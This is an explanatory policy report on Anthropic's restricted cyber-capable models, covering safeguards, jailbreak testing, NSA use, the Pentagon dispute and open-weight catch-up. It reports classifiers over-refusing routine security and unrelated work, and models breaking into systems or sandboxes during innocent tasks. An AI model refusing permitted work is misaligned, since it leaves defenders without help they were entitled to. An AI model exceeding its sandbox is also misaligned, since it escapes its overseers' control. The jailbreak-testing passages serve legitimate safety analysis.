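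Published results on how often safeguards miss attacks are good but limited. One of Anthropic's outside partners sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and avoiding detection. The model complied with none, even with any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques added. A real attacker would not stop after one message or use only known techniques. In a longer internal test, an automated attacker had 400 turns to complete mostly simple tasks and could start again whenever the safeguards blocked it. It sometimes succeeded against Anthropic's public models, although Fable 5 resisted better than earlier ones. Anthropic had seen no success on more realistic tasks against the finished product.

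False alarms are harder to measure from the published figures. Anthropic said at launch that the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5 percent of Fable 5's sessions. This figure includes justified blocks, and it covers biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model as well as hacking. It is also an average over all users, most of whom never ask about security, so people who work in security may trigger the classifiers far more often. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, found that Fable 5 passed his routine work on incident response and basic forensics to Opus 4.8, according to a report on longform.social. His experience suggests that the classifiers were responding to the topic of security more than to signs of bad intent.

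The safeguards can also interfere with work unrelated to security. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, so a difference between their scores comes from the safeguards. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and paddo writes that it lost those points on tasks that didn't involve hacking.

Anthropic has reduced the problem since June. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports a 60 percent cut in false alarms with Fable 5.1, though Anthropic acknowledged that the model's safeguards were still more likely to intervene than those on Claude Opus 5. In November, Fable 5.2 blocked 55 percent fewer requests in early tests, and Anthropic said its safeguards were as strong as before, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec,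 2026). The two percentages can't be combined, because the first covers only false alarms and the second covers all blocked requests. Neither measures how often the model still refuses to help security researchers.

A researcher whose work repeatedly triggers the classifiers can apply for verification. The German administrator van de Meer (2026) applied on the day that Opus 5.5 broke off an answer and a weaker model took over. He explains in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so users may not be able to tell what triggered them. This is a particular problem after a break-in, when a defender has to show the model the attacker's code. A hospital that discovers an attack on a Friday night can't wait several days for approval, so it needs to apply in advance.

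### From Mythos Preview to Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. In the last month before the launch, it moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. The company wrote that it wanted to release Fable safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". These included a large safety margin and sending most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8.

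The public therefore received a Mythos-class model for programming, research and office work, but not for hacking. As long as the classifiers held, the release on 9 June changed very little for someone who wanted an exploit. Only a week earlier, Anthropic had written that no developer had the safeguards such a model needed. It had no filter that could reliably tell a defender from an attacker, but it could release the model by blocking nearly everything either might ask for.

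With later releases, Mythos-level hacking has become cheaper and has spread from about 50 organisations to a much larger group of applicants, but Anthropic has not offered it to the public. Mythos Preview's partners paid $25 per million input tokens, while Fable 5 cost $10 and Fable 5.2 costs $8. With Fable 5.2, Anthropic again offered the less restricted Mythos version only to organisations that pass its verification programmes for security or the life sciences.

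### The delay of November 2026

Three weeks after the launch of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was holding back its latest frontier model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted six more weeks, until around 11 January 2027, to strengthen the safeguards. Amodei said the company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied by then.

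Amodei's essay said Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". It said the company had also limited its own employees' use of a frontier model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring and controls. Johnson treats both restrictions as applying to the company's latest model, although Amodei's wording could refer to more than one.

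The limit on employees is meant to stop the model itself from breaking into a system while it works on an innocent task, as some companies' models did during the summer. Misuse classifiers were not built for this danger.

In June, Anthropic had solved a similar problem by blocking more. It could probably have widened the safety margin again in November instead of delaying the launch. But that would have undone some of the improvement it had just advertised for Fable 5.2, and a wider margin doesn't help against an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak.

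Anthropic also gave outside evaluators, including the testing organisation METR, access similar to that of its employees. The company will experiment with waiting two weeks before using a frontier model to train later ones, far less than the 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposal for legislation. Amodei hoped the pause would encourage other companies to support a wider one, but he did not promise to hold back while competitors moved ahead. Since Anthropic's scaling policy contains no threshold for hacking, the company will decide for itself in January whether the classifiers are good enough.

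## What do security agencies gain, and where do their interests conflict?

A security agency that learns early about a model that can hack can fix its own systems before attackers have a similar model. It can also use the model to break into foreign networks. These aims conflict because the agency's own country and its targets often use the same software. Once the agency reports a flaw so that everyone can fix it, the agency can't rely on that flaw for spying. US interests also conflict over Anthropic itself. The Defense Department ordered the removal of the company's products in March 2026, but by April the NSA, which is part of that department, was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

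### What early knowledge is worth

Early warning helps most with repairs that take longer than installing a patch. If officials learn in February that a model can write exploits for an old type of router, they can move their most sensitive traffic to other equipment by April, even if replacing every router takes another year.

Officials also learn what rivals may soon have. Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, which runs the military's hacking operations, told Nextgov/FCW that other models typically follow soon after one like Mythos Preview. Just Security warned that the model's capabilities could put advanced hacking within reach of many more governments and criminal groups. Washington thinks China may be about six months behind in developing the most powerful models, according to *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language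 article that draws on a New York Times report. If so, officials who examine a model in February can see roughly what they could face by August, or sooner if a rival steals it.

Agencies also want such models for their own operations. In June, the Financial Times reported that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA. Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, took the report to mean that the agency was already using Mythos to attack. Sizov (2026), in *АНБ готує Anthropic Mythos для використання в кіберопераціях*, a Ukrainian account of the same report, said it was unclear whether the model played an active part in hacking operations. According to Antipov, by August the NSA had permission to use versions of Mythos experimentally, and was testing American military networks and looking for weak points in the infrastructure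 of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. These accounts all rely on anonymous sources, and they describe preparation for attacks more clearly than any actual attack.

### Fix the flaw or use it?

Suppose an NSA analyst discovers the missing length check in the hospital X-ray program from the earlier example, and a foreign military hospital uses the same program. The NSA could take over the hospital's server by sending it one overlong name, then learn how many wounded soldiers the hospital is treating. But 300 American hospitals also run the program, and a criminal who found the flaw could stop their scans. If the NSA tells the maker, the patch will protect the American hospitals and, eventually, the foreign one.

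Adamski expected Mythos Preview to lead to "a real equity conversation" about such cases. An equity, in this sense, is an agency's stake in what happens to a flaw. The US government has a procedure for these decisions, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Its public charter, the U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), favours disclosure unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw. The process works as follows:

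1. The agency that learns of a flaw submits it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends either disclosing it or keeping it secret.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day. Any agency with a stake in the flaw has five business days to agree or object.
3. If an agency objects, specialists from both sides meet within seven business days to look for a compromise.
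4. If they find none, the Equities Review Board decides, by majority vote if necessary. Its members come from the intelligence agencies and from departments such as Homeland Security, Commerce and the Treasury.
5. An agency that disagrees with the board can take the dispute to the National Security Council at the White House.
6. If the government decides to disclose, it tells the maker within seven business days where possible. If it keeps the flaw, the board looks at the case again every year.

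The agencies weigh how many people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful the flaw is for spying. Homeland Security would probably object, on behalf of the 300 hospitals, to keeping the X-ray program's flaw secret, and the NSA could lose the vote. But the other departments can only vote on flaws that somebody submits, and they can't easily find out about one that the NSA kept to itself.

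### Does the process cover flaws that AI finds?

A flaw that the NSA finds with Mythos should go through the process like any other. The charter applies when the government learns of a new flaw that is not publicly known, whether a person or a model found it. But the charter excludes configuration mistakes, such as a server still using its factory password. If a model breaks into a network through ten such mistakes, the board may have nothing to discuss.

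If Anthropic's own staff find a flaw and report it only to the software's maintainer, the government never learns of it and the process doesn't apply. It is less clear whether the process applies when a company tells the government about a flaw before a patch exists. The U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process* (2015), an earlier version of the policy, expressly included flaws that the private sector or foreign allies had disclosed to the government. The 2017 wording is broad enough to include them too, although its statement of purpose emphasises flaws "discovered by" the government. Under the 2017 policy, agreements with private companies can also limit what the government may disclose. An AI developer's contract with an agency could therefore affect whether a software maker hears about a flaw.

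The problem mostly disappears if the developer tells the maintainer no later than the agency, because a patch is then on the way.

The number of flaws is a bigger problem than the wording. If agencies using AI submitted 1,000 flaws a month and each board member spent half an hour on each, every member would need 500 hours a month, the work of about three full-time employees. *After the Flood* (Daniel and Healey, 2026) argues that the process must change to handle the large number of flaws AI will discover.

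AI also makes a secret flaw less valuable. Suppose an agency keeps 100 flaws to itself. If outsiders find 5 percent of them a year, 95 are still secret after twelve months. If outsiders with good models find 10 percent of the remaining flaws every month, only about 28 are still secret after the same period. Ofonagoro (2026) describes this prospect in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*. Faster discovery strengthens the argument for disclosure, because the agency gives up less by reporting a flaw and the public runs a greater risk if it doesn't. But it also gives the agency a reason to use its exploits quickly, before they stop working.

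A restricted release slows this loss because fewer outsiders have the model. The NSA could therefore benefit from a long restriction, or from a list of partners that leaves out the makers of software it wants to break into. No public evidence suggests that the agency has pushed for either, but its director decides which models the June executive order covers, and the list of partners is secret.

### The NSA's test of Mythos

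On 11 June, Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He said General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, had told him this. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* explains that the government was testing its own systems, though many people online thought an AI had hacked the NSA from outside.

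An unnamed US official gave a more modest account in the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Anthropic had run the test with US intelligence agencies through Project Glasswing. The model identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but the official said this did not mean it could exploit them in that time.

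Both statements could be true if the model found the flaws in hours and people then helped it break in. Shashank Joshi, who quoted Warner in The Economist, thought the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools "under very particular conditions", and regretted not saying so. Warner was also arguing for mandatory testing before release, so he had a reason to choose a dramatic example.

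The NSA and Anthropic both declined to comment to the Associated Press, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* noted that no agency had publicly confirmed the claim. Nobody has published the number of systems, what access the testers gave the model at the start, or whether anyone was defending the networks. It is also unclear whether "our" systems meant the NSA's own or the whole government's. Classified networks are normally separate from the internet, so the testers probably started the model inside, as UK AISI did in its simulated company network. A foreign hacker would first have to break into the network.

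Even the official's modest account supports giving defenders early access, because the agencies found weaknesses in some of their most sensitive systems through their own test. The account is much weaker evidence that an outsider with access to Mythos could read American secrets.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to drop Anthropic's restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

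On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in his department's systems posed "a significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. The label also bars defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. This is strange, because Anthropic's engineers were reportedly inside the NSA by June. Antipov cites a former senior official who said giving up Mythos completely would amount to unilateral disarmament.

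The government has had trouble keeping to one policy. In early June, a presidential memo called for deeper partnerships between security agencies and AI companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). Within weeks, parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5 because of White House limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). In mid-July, the Air Force told major contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons software by 1 September, but a month later it said they could leave the products in place for now. The military says it has almost entirely replaced the government version of Claude with other companies' models.

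Anthropic went to two courts because the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk under two separate legal powers (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful. She called it retaliation and wrote that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). In early September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, insisted that the company was still a supply chain risk (Milwaukee Sun, *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*).

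On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one. The majority held that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk.

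Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth had skipped the required notice and chance to respond (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it. Going into December, Anthropic had one ruling in its favour and one against it.

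### Can a developer be candid with such a government?

Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos Preview during a dispute with the Pentagon, so a conflict with one department doesn't have to end all cooperation with the government. But the same government can buy a company's model, oppose the company in court and restrict its products. A developer therefore has to expect that anything it tells one office may reach the others.

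This can distort a briefing. A developer has a reason to stress how powerful its model is when briefing a possible customer. It also has a reason to play down weaknesses in the safeguards when briefing a regulator, particularly since the Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline over a single reported bypass.

Suppose a developer finds, a week before launch, that one in 200 attempts to get past its model's safeguards produces a working exploit. If it tells the government, officials may delay the launch. If it stays silent and an outside researcher finds the same weakness a month later, it can expect something worse than a delay. A sensible company will report what others are likely to discover anyway. It has much less reason to volunteer what only its staff could know, such as a worrying result from an internal test that outsiders cannot repeat.

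The appeals court's ruling adds to the problem because the majority accepted a developer's restrictions on its model as part of the evidence of a security risk. Officials need to know what a model will refuse to do, but a developer might now describe its restrictions vaguely, or drop them to keep the contract. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, warns that the decision leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk. The Pentagon does need to know that a model it relies on won't refuse an order in the middle of an operation, but it could buy from another developer without barring its contractors from using Claude.

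Aviation offers a partial solution. American pilots report safety mistakes to NASA, which runs the reporting system for the aviation regulator. NASA removes the pilots' names and has no power to punish them. Developers could likewise report to a testing body that neither buys models nor restricts them, with limits on what it may pass on. The Commerce Department's testing centre was the obvious candidate, but it belongs to the department that imposed the export controls, and senior staff were due to move to the White House. Until such a body exists, officials will learn more from testing a model themselves than from asking its developer.

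### Leaks, favours and allies

An agency that kept its own copy of an AI model on a classified network could lose control of it. The Washington Times (2017) reported that the US government had lost control of classified hacking tools, which others then used in large attacks in the United States and abroad. One of these attacks, WannaCry, disrupted British hospitals in May 2017.

Officials may also be reluctant to act against a company they work closely with. An agency that relies on Anthropic's engineers has a reason to go easy on the company's next model, and companies that accept the Pentagon's terms can take over Anthropic's military contracts, but neither has much to do with how safe a model is.

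Allies have even less influence. *Anthropic's Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the other Five Eyes governments lost access without warning when the June export controls took effect. UK AISI was among those cut off. The same month, the alliance warned that frontier AI could speed up both cyberattacks and defence. Allies are also exposed to any flaw that Washington decides to keep secret, since British and American hospitals often buy the same software, and no ally has a vote on the Equities Review Board.

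### The case for early access anyway

These conflicts would remain even if developers stopped briefing the agencies. The NSA was breaking into foreign networks long before Mythos Preview, and it could use a rival developer's model or an open-weight one. But without briefings, the government would lose the chance to find flaws in its own systems first. American society also depends heavily on vulnerable software, so it has a lot to gain when software makers fix flaws, even if its spies lose some exploits.

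The government does sometimes disclose flaws it could have exploited. An official told FCW, in *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017), that it had "given up some really exquisite capabilities" by doing so. The new clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, could pass more of the benefit on to the public. In Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), experts called the government's promises for it overblown but said it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

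This argument is convincing for the government's own networks, where the agency that finds a flaw also suffers if it stays open, but less convincing for other networks. A hospital benefits from the NSA's access to Mythos only if the NSA reports what it finds, and the hospital can't check whether it does. The argument would be much stronger if the government published how many flaws its agencies find with AI each year, how many they report, and how long they keep the rest secret. Publishing these figures wouldn't reveal any exploits.

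## Does holding a model back protect anyone?

The restricted release of Mythos Preview helped a small group of large companies find and fix many more flaws in their own software, but nobody has yet shown that it reduced the number of attacks. The head start was also short. By November 2026, seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, anyone could download a Chinese model that did about as well in British hacking tests as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview.

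### What the first partners did with the model

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) measures what changed at the companies that got Mythos Preview early. It covers 177,104 software flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026. Nearly all come from the CVE list, an international register that numbers each disclosed flaw and names the affected products. The other 720 appear only in China's national database. Two catalogues of known attacks show which flaws attackers used.

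The thirteen firms counted as having access are Glasswing's launch partners, including Anthropic, and IBM, which joined in May. Mosk compared them with 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to small router makers. Anthropic has barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of those firms could join Glasswing. Other Western firms are less useful for comparison after May, because some may have been among the unnamed organisations that joined in June. Adding nine Russian firms, which Anthropic also bars, did not change the result, because they had published only ten flaws in the period.

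The study compares how fast the two groups' disclosures grew. If the partners' disclosures rose to 2.4 times their earlier level while the Chinese firms' rose to 1.1 times, the estimated effect of access would be 2.4 divided by 1.1, or about 2.2 times, because Mythos Preview can't explain the growth that both groups shared. This estimate is valid only if both groups' disclosures would have grown at the same rate without Glasswing. They had grown at roughly similar rates in the months before, and when Mosk repeated the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier, it showed no effect.

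Between October 2025 and September 2026, access to the model raised the number of flaws that partner firms disclosed by about 120 percent, or some 36 more per firm each month on top of an earlier average of 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose by about 150 percent, and disclosures of flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely without a password roughly doubled. The partners also found many more flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check, so the gains were not limited to crashes that are easy to find.

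The extra flaws look like new discoveries. Flaws from a backlog should have waited a long time for publication, but the median wait after a firm reserved a CVE number fell from 75 days to 22. The number of published flaws found by the average partner's own staff rose from about 4 a month before access to 32 a month afterwards.

The Glasswing firms did not become slower at fixing flaws either, at least those that reached the public. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes outside researchers' findings to software makers, records how long each maker takes to issue a fix. Its records rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent at these firms. But unfixed flaws may not appear in such records. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across all thirteen firms. Many of the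 other flaws may still be unpatched.

### Fewer attacks, or only more flaws?

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 percent of the partners' flaws within a month of publication. After it, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms. The number of flaws that attackers exploited did not change, so the lower share does not by itself show a large gain in safety.

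An invented example shows how both can be true. A firm publishes 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14 of them, or 1.4 percent. With Mythos Preview, the firm publishes 2,200 flaws and attackers again exploit 14. The share falls to about 0.6 percent, but no attacks were prevented. A firm that searches its own code will almost always lower the share this way, because the flaws it adds to the total are ones nobody was exploiting. Many zero-days, by contrast, are discovered only when somebody notices an attack.

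The Glasswing partners still suffered about four zero-day attacks a month. That number should have fallen if Glasswing had already taken useful flaws away from attackers. But attackers had probably developed most of the exploits for these attacks before the launch, so the benefit may take longer to appear. Mosk calls the fall in the share "suggestive rather than established". The attack counts can rule out a doubling, but not a moderate rise or fall.

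Despite worries that Glasswing would help attackers by publishing so many flaws, no wave of attacks followed. Programs demonstrating how to exploit the partners' flaws did become more common, roughly in line with disclosures. However, this result covers only flaws published by the end of May, each tracked for three months. For nearly all of that time, attackers could not download a model anywhere near as capable as Mythos Preview.

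### How alike are the two groups of firms?

The thirteen partners are much larger than the Chinese firms. Even the 27 best-known Chinese companies averaged only five disclosed flaws a month before the launch. Five of them, mostly makers of routers and other network equipment, account for about two thirds of the group's total. Comparing growth rates adjusts for a constant difference in size, but not for the possibility that a large American software company may have reacted differently to the events of 2026 than a small router maker in Shenzhen.

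China also requires firms to report a flaw to the government within two days and bars researchers from sharing details with most organisations abroad. Mosk found no sign that China tightened these rules around the launch. Attacks on Chinese products also come to light later, a median of 175 days after a flaw is published, compared with the day of publication for the partners' products. Within three months of publication, the study could count only eight exploited flaws at the Chinese firms, against 59 at the partners, so the comparison of attack rates is based on very few cases.

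As a check, Mosk compared the partners with 26 large firms from outside China, which are more similar to them than the Chinese firms are. In this comparison, disclosures rose by only about 40 percent. The comparison has to stop in May, before Glasswing expanded, and this shorter period may explain the smaller rise more than the choice of firms does. The partners' lead over the Chinese firms was also much smaller in April and May than it later became.

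By the later months, the partners could also use other new American models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the Chinese firms could not. Anthropic had given the partners free usage, and the publicity gave every security team a reason to search harder. The study can't fully separate these influences from the effect of Mythos Preview. The 120 percent figure is best read as the effect of joining Glasswing in 2026, with everything that came with it, compared with relying on Chinese AI tools.

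More importantly, the study doesn't compare a restricted release with a general one. It shows that giving defenders a strong model helps them find flaws, but the partners would have had Mythos Preview either way. To learn whether keeping the model from everyone else prevented attacks, a researcher would need to know what criminals would have done with it in April, and no public data can show that.

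### How long did the head start last?

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and UK AISI soon found the two models about equal. But GPT-5.5 was worse at writing exploits. It scored 40.7 on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests, against 57.2 for Mythos Preview, and it wrote working exploits for 120 of ExploitGym's 898 flaws, against 157 for Mythos Preview. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), OpenAI's restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber was ahead of Mythos 5 on key benchmarks by late June.

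Defenders lose their head start over all attackers once an equally capable open-weight model is released, whereas a rival's closed model helps only attackers who can get past its safeguards or vetting. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI (2026) likewise judged GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, to be as skilled at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February.

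On 23 July the two institutes published a joint test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a few days before its weights were due for release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a score of 32 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 didn't gain full control in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest US models did so in an average of 20. It reached step 17 of 32 on average in "The Last Ones", the simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models.

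Kimi K3 finished the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, even though its averages were well behind. Mythos Preview was the first model to do this, in April. A criminal with many possible targets might accept a model that succeeds one time in ten, particularly since Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. UK AISI and CAISI had switched off the US models' safeguards for the comparison, so a customer using the public versions would have got less help from them than the testers did.

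Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, followed in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability and gave selected security partners access first. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, slightly above Mythos Preview's 83 percent. But Z.ai had trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities, and CyberGym was already so easy that it could not distinguish between the best models.

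Researchers disagree about whether GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in September that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry placed GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index. Counting back from August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. The two accounts are partly compatible, because GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits and still do so less often than Mythos Preview.

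The evidence became stronger in December. Moonshot AI had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared it with Mythos 5 on new simulated networks. These had better security than the old ones, but again nobody was defending them. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. With so few attempts, these differences could easily be luck, but the results give no reason to think Mythos 5 was still ahead. Each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42.

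| Model | Who could get it | Time since 7 April | Compared with Anthropic's Mythos models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Anyone, with safeguards | 16 days | Level with Mythos Preview on UK AISI's tests, behind at writing exploits |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Vetted defenders | About 11 weeks | Ahead of Mythos 5 on key benchmarks |
| Kimi K3 | Anyone, as open weights | Nearly 4 months | Clearly behind, but finished one network attack |
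| GLM-5.3 | Anyone, as open weights | Nearly 5 months | Disputed |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Anyone, as open weights | About 7 months | Level with Mythos 5 on three simulated networks |

Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that by then two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten the hardest network UK AISI had built, which neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete. Developers can therefore give defenders a new head start each time closed models become more skilled. According to Martin, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

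It is too early to say how much harm the open models have done. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical disclosures in October, which people named "Black October", and reports that emergency responders were under strain. Lambert took it as the moment AI's cyber risks began to materialise. But defenders with good models also cause disclosures, so a rise in successful attacks would be much better evidence against open release.

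### Does the danger lie in the model or in the software around it?

A developer that withholds a model holds back only one part of a hacking system. The model needs other software to open files, run programs and check whether an attack worked. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, argue that this software supplies much of the ability people attribute to the model. They consider restricting access to the model necessary but not sufficient.

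Their experiment used a model small enough to run on an ordinary home computer. It has 1.2 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model), while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. The researchers planted nine flaws in a program and combined the small model with hand-built tools. One looked for suspicious patterns in the code, another supplied a prepared collection of attacks, and a third confirmed memory errors when the program ran. The whole system found all nine flaws, but without the tools, the model produced no confirmed crashes and named the right line of code for only two.

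The experiment is good evidence that a test score can be due mostly to the software rather than the model, but weak evidence that a criminal could replace Mythos Preview with a small model. Nearly all the skill came from the people who wrote the patterns and prepared the attacks for a program with planted flaws. An attacker looking for an unknown flaw in a well-checked browser would not have those patterns and attacks to start from.

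Riegler and colleagues also describe a stronger case, a system called AgentFlow that rewrites the software around its model to improve results. With the same model, success rates on one set of 89 tasks ranged from 20 to 80 percent depending on the software. Using an open-weight model, AgentFlow found ten zero-days in a widely used browser, two of them critical. The search took 192 specialised processors seven days, or about 32,000 processor-hours. A government or a well-funded criminal group could run such a search, but most people who might misuse a chatbot could not.

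The need for skill is therefore a real obstacle, but it may not last. One capable person can build and publish software that others can use without understanding it. Better models also need less of this software. Johnson (2026), in *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, reports that cheap models used to get lost in long hacking tasks but by August could complete moderately complex ones. Users can afford to run these models many times on the same problem, and the security company XBOW, which did the testing, found that this sometimes lets them overtake the best models.

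Organising several copies of a model to work together can help it find flaws as much as changing the model. In an Anthropic experiment on 15 open-source projects, AI agents working separately found 21 flaws, while agents that shared information found 266. The second group used about four times as many tokens, so it found roughly three times as many flaws per token. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the American defence contractor Booz Allen, also warns that testing models on their own understates the risk.

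Good software extends what a model can do, but it adds little to a model that can't follow a long task. Keeping the best model from attackers therefore still makes their work slower and more expensive. But it doesn't firmly limit what they can do, and a government that considers only who has access to Mythos will underestimate some attackers.

### Who is left exposed?

A restricted release protects the customers of the chosen companies first. The hospitals from the earlier example benefit if the maker of their X-ray program has access, but a hospital that bought its program from a smaller firm without access does not. An attacker who finds the large suppliers' software harder to break into may target the smaller firm instead.

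Outside security researchers reduce this inequality a little by moving from the partners' code to that of other firms. Many of them earn money by reporting flaws to large companies, and after April they had to compete with staff who had Mythos Preview. Mosk followed 7,237 such researchers. Those who had previously worked only on the partners' code stayed in the profession, but they reported 57 percent fewer flaws there than researchers with no such history, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China. Part of the decline may have begun before the launch, and the effect was small for each person, about one fewer flaw in the partners' code every two years. Newer researchers reported many more flaws to the partners, so outsiders as a whole did not abandon them.

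A company that can pay someone to fix flaws welcomes more attention from researchers, but a volunteer who maintains a program in their spare time may struggle to keep up. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down even when the reports it sent them had been checked. Giving them a model that finds more flaws would not give them more time to fix them. Finished patches, or money to pay for another maintainer, would help them more.

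Whole countries can also be left without access. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, argue that the June export controls proved a dependence on American models that had been theoretical. Most governments cannot build their own alternative, because two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI and the cost of a leading model at least doubles every year. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend agreements that guarantee access, shared regional projects and open-weight models that a country can run on its own computers. They also note that basic security failings still cause most successful break-ins, so a country without Mythos can do a great deal to protect itself by installing patches on time.

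For America's allies, open-weight models are an awkward substitute for a withheld American model, because the best ones are now Chinese. If the US government or an American company cuts off a British hospital's supplier from a model, the supplier's most capable alternative may be Chinese. Withholding a model for security reasons can therefore create a dependence on Chinese models that the same officials would consider a security problem.

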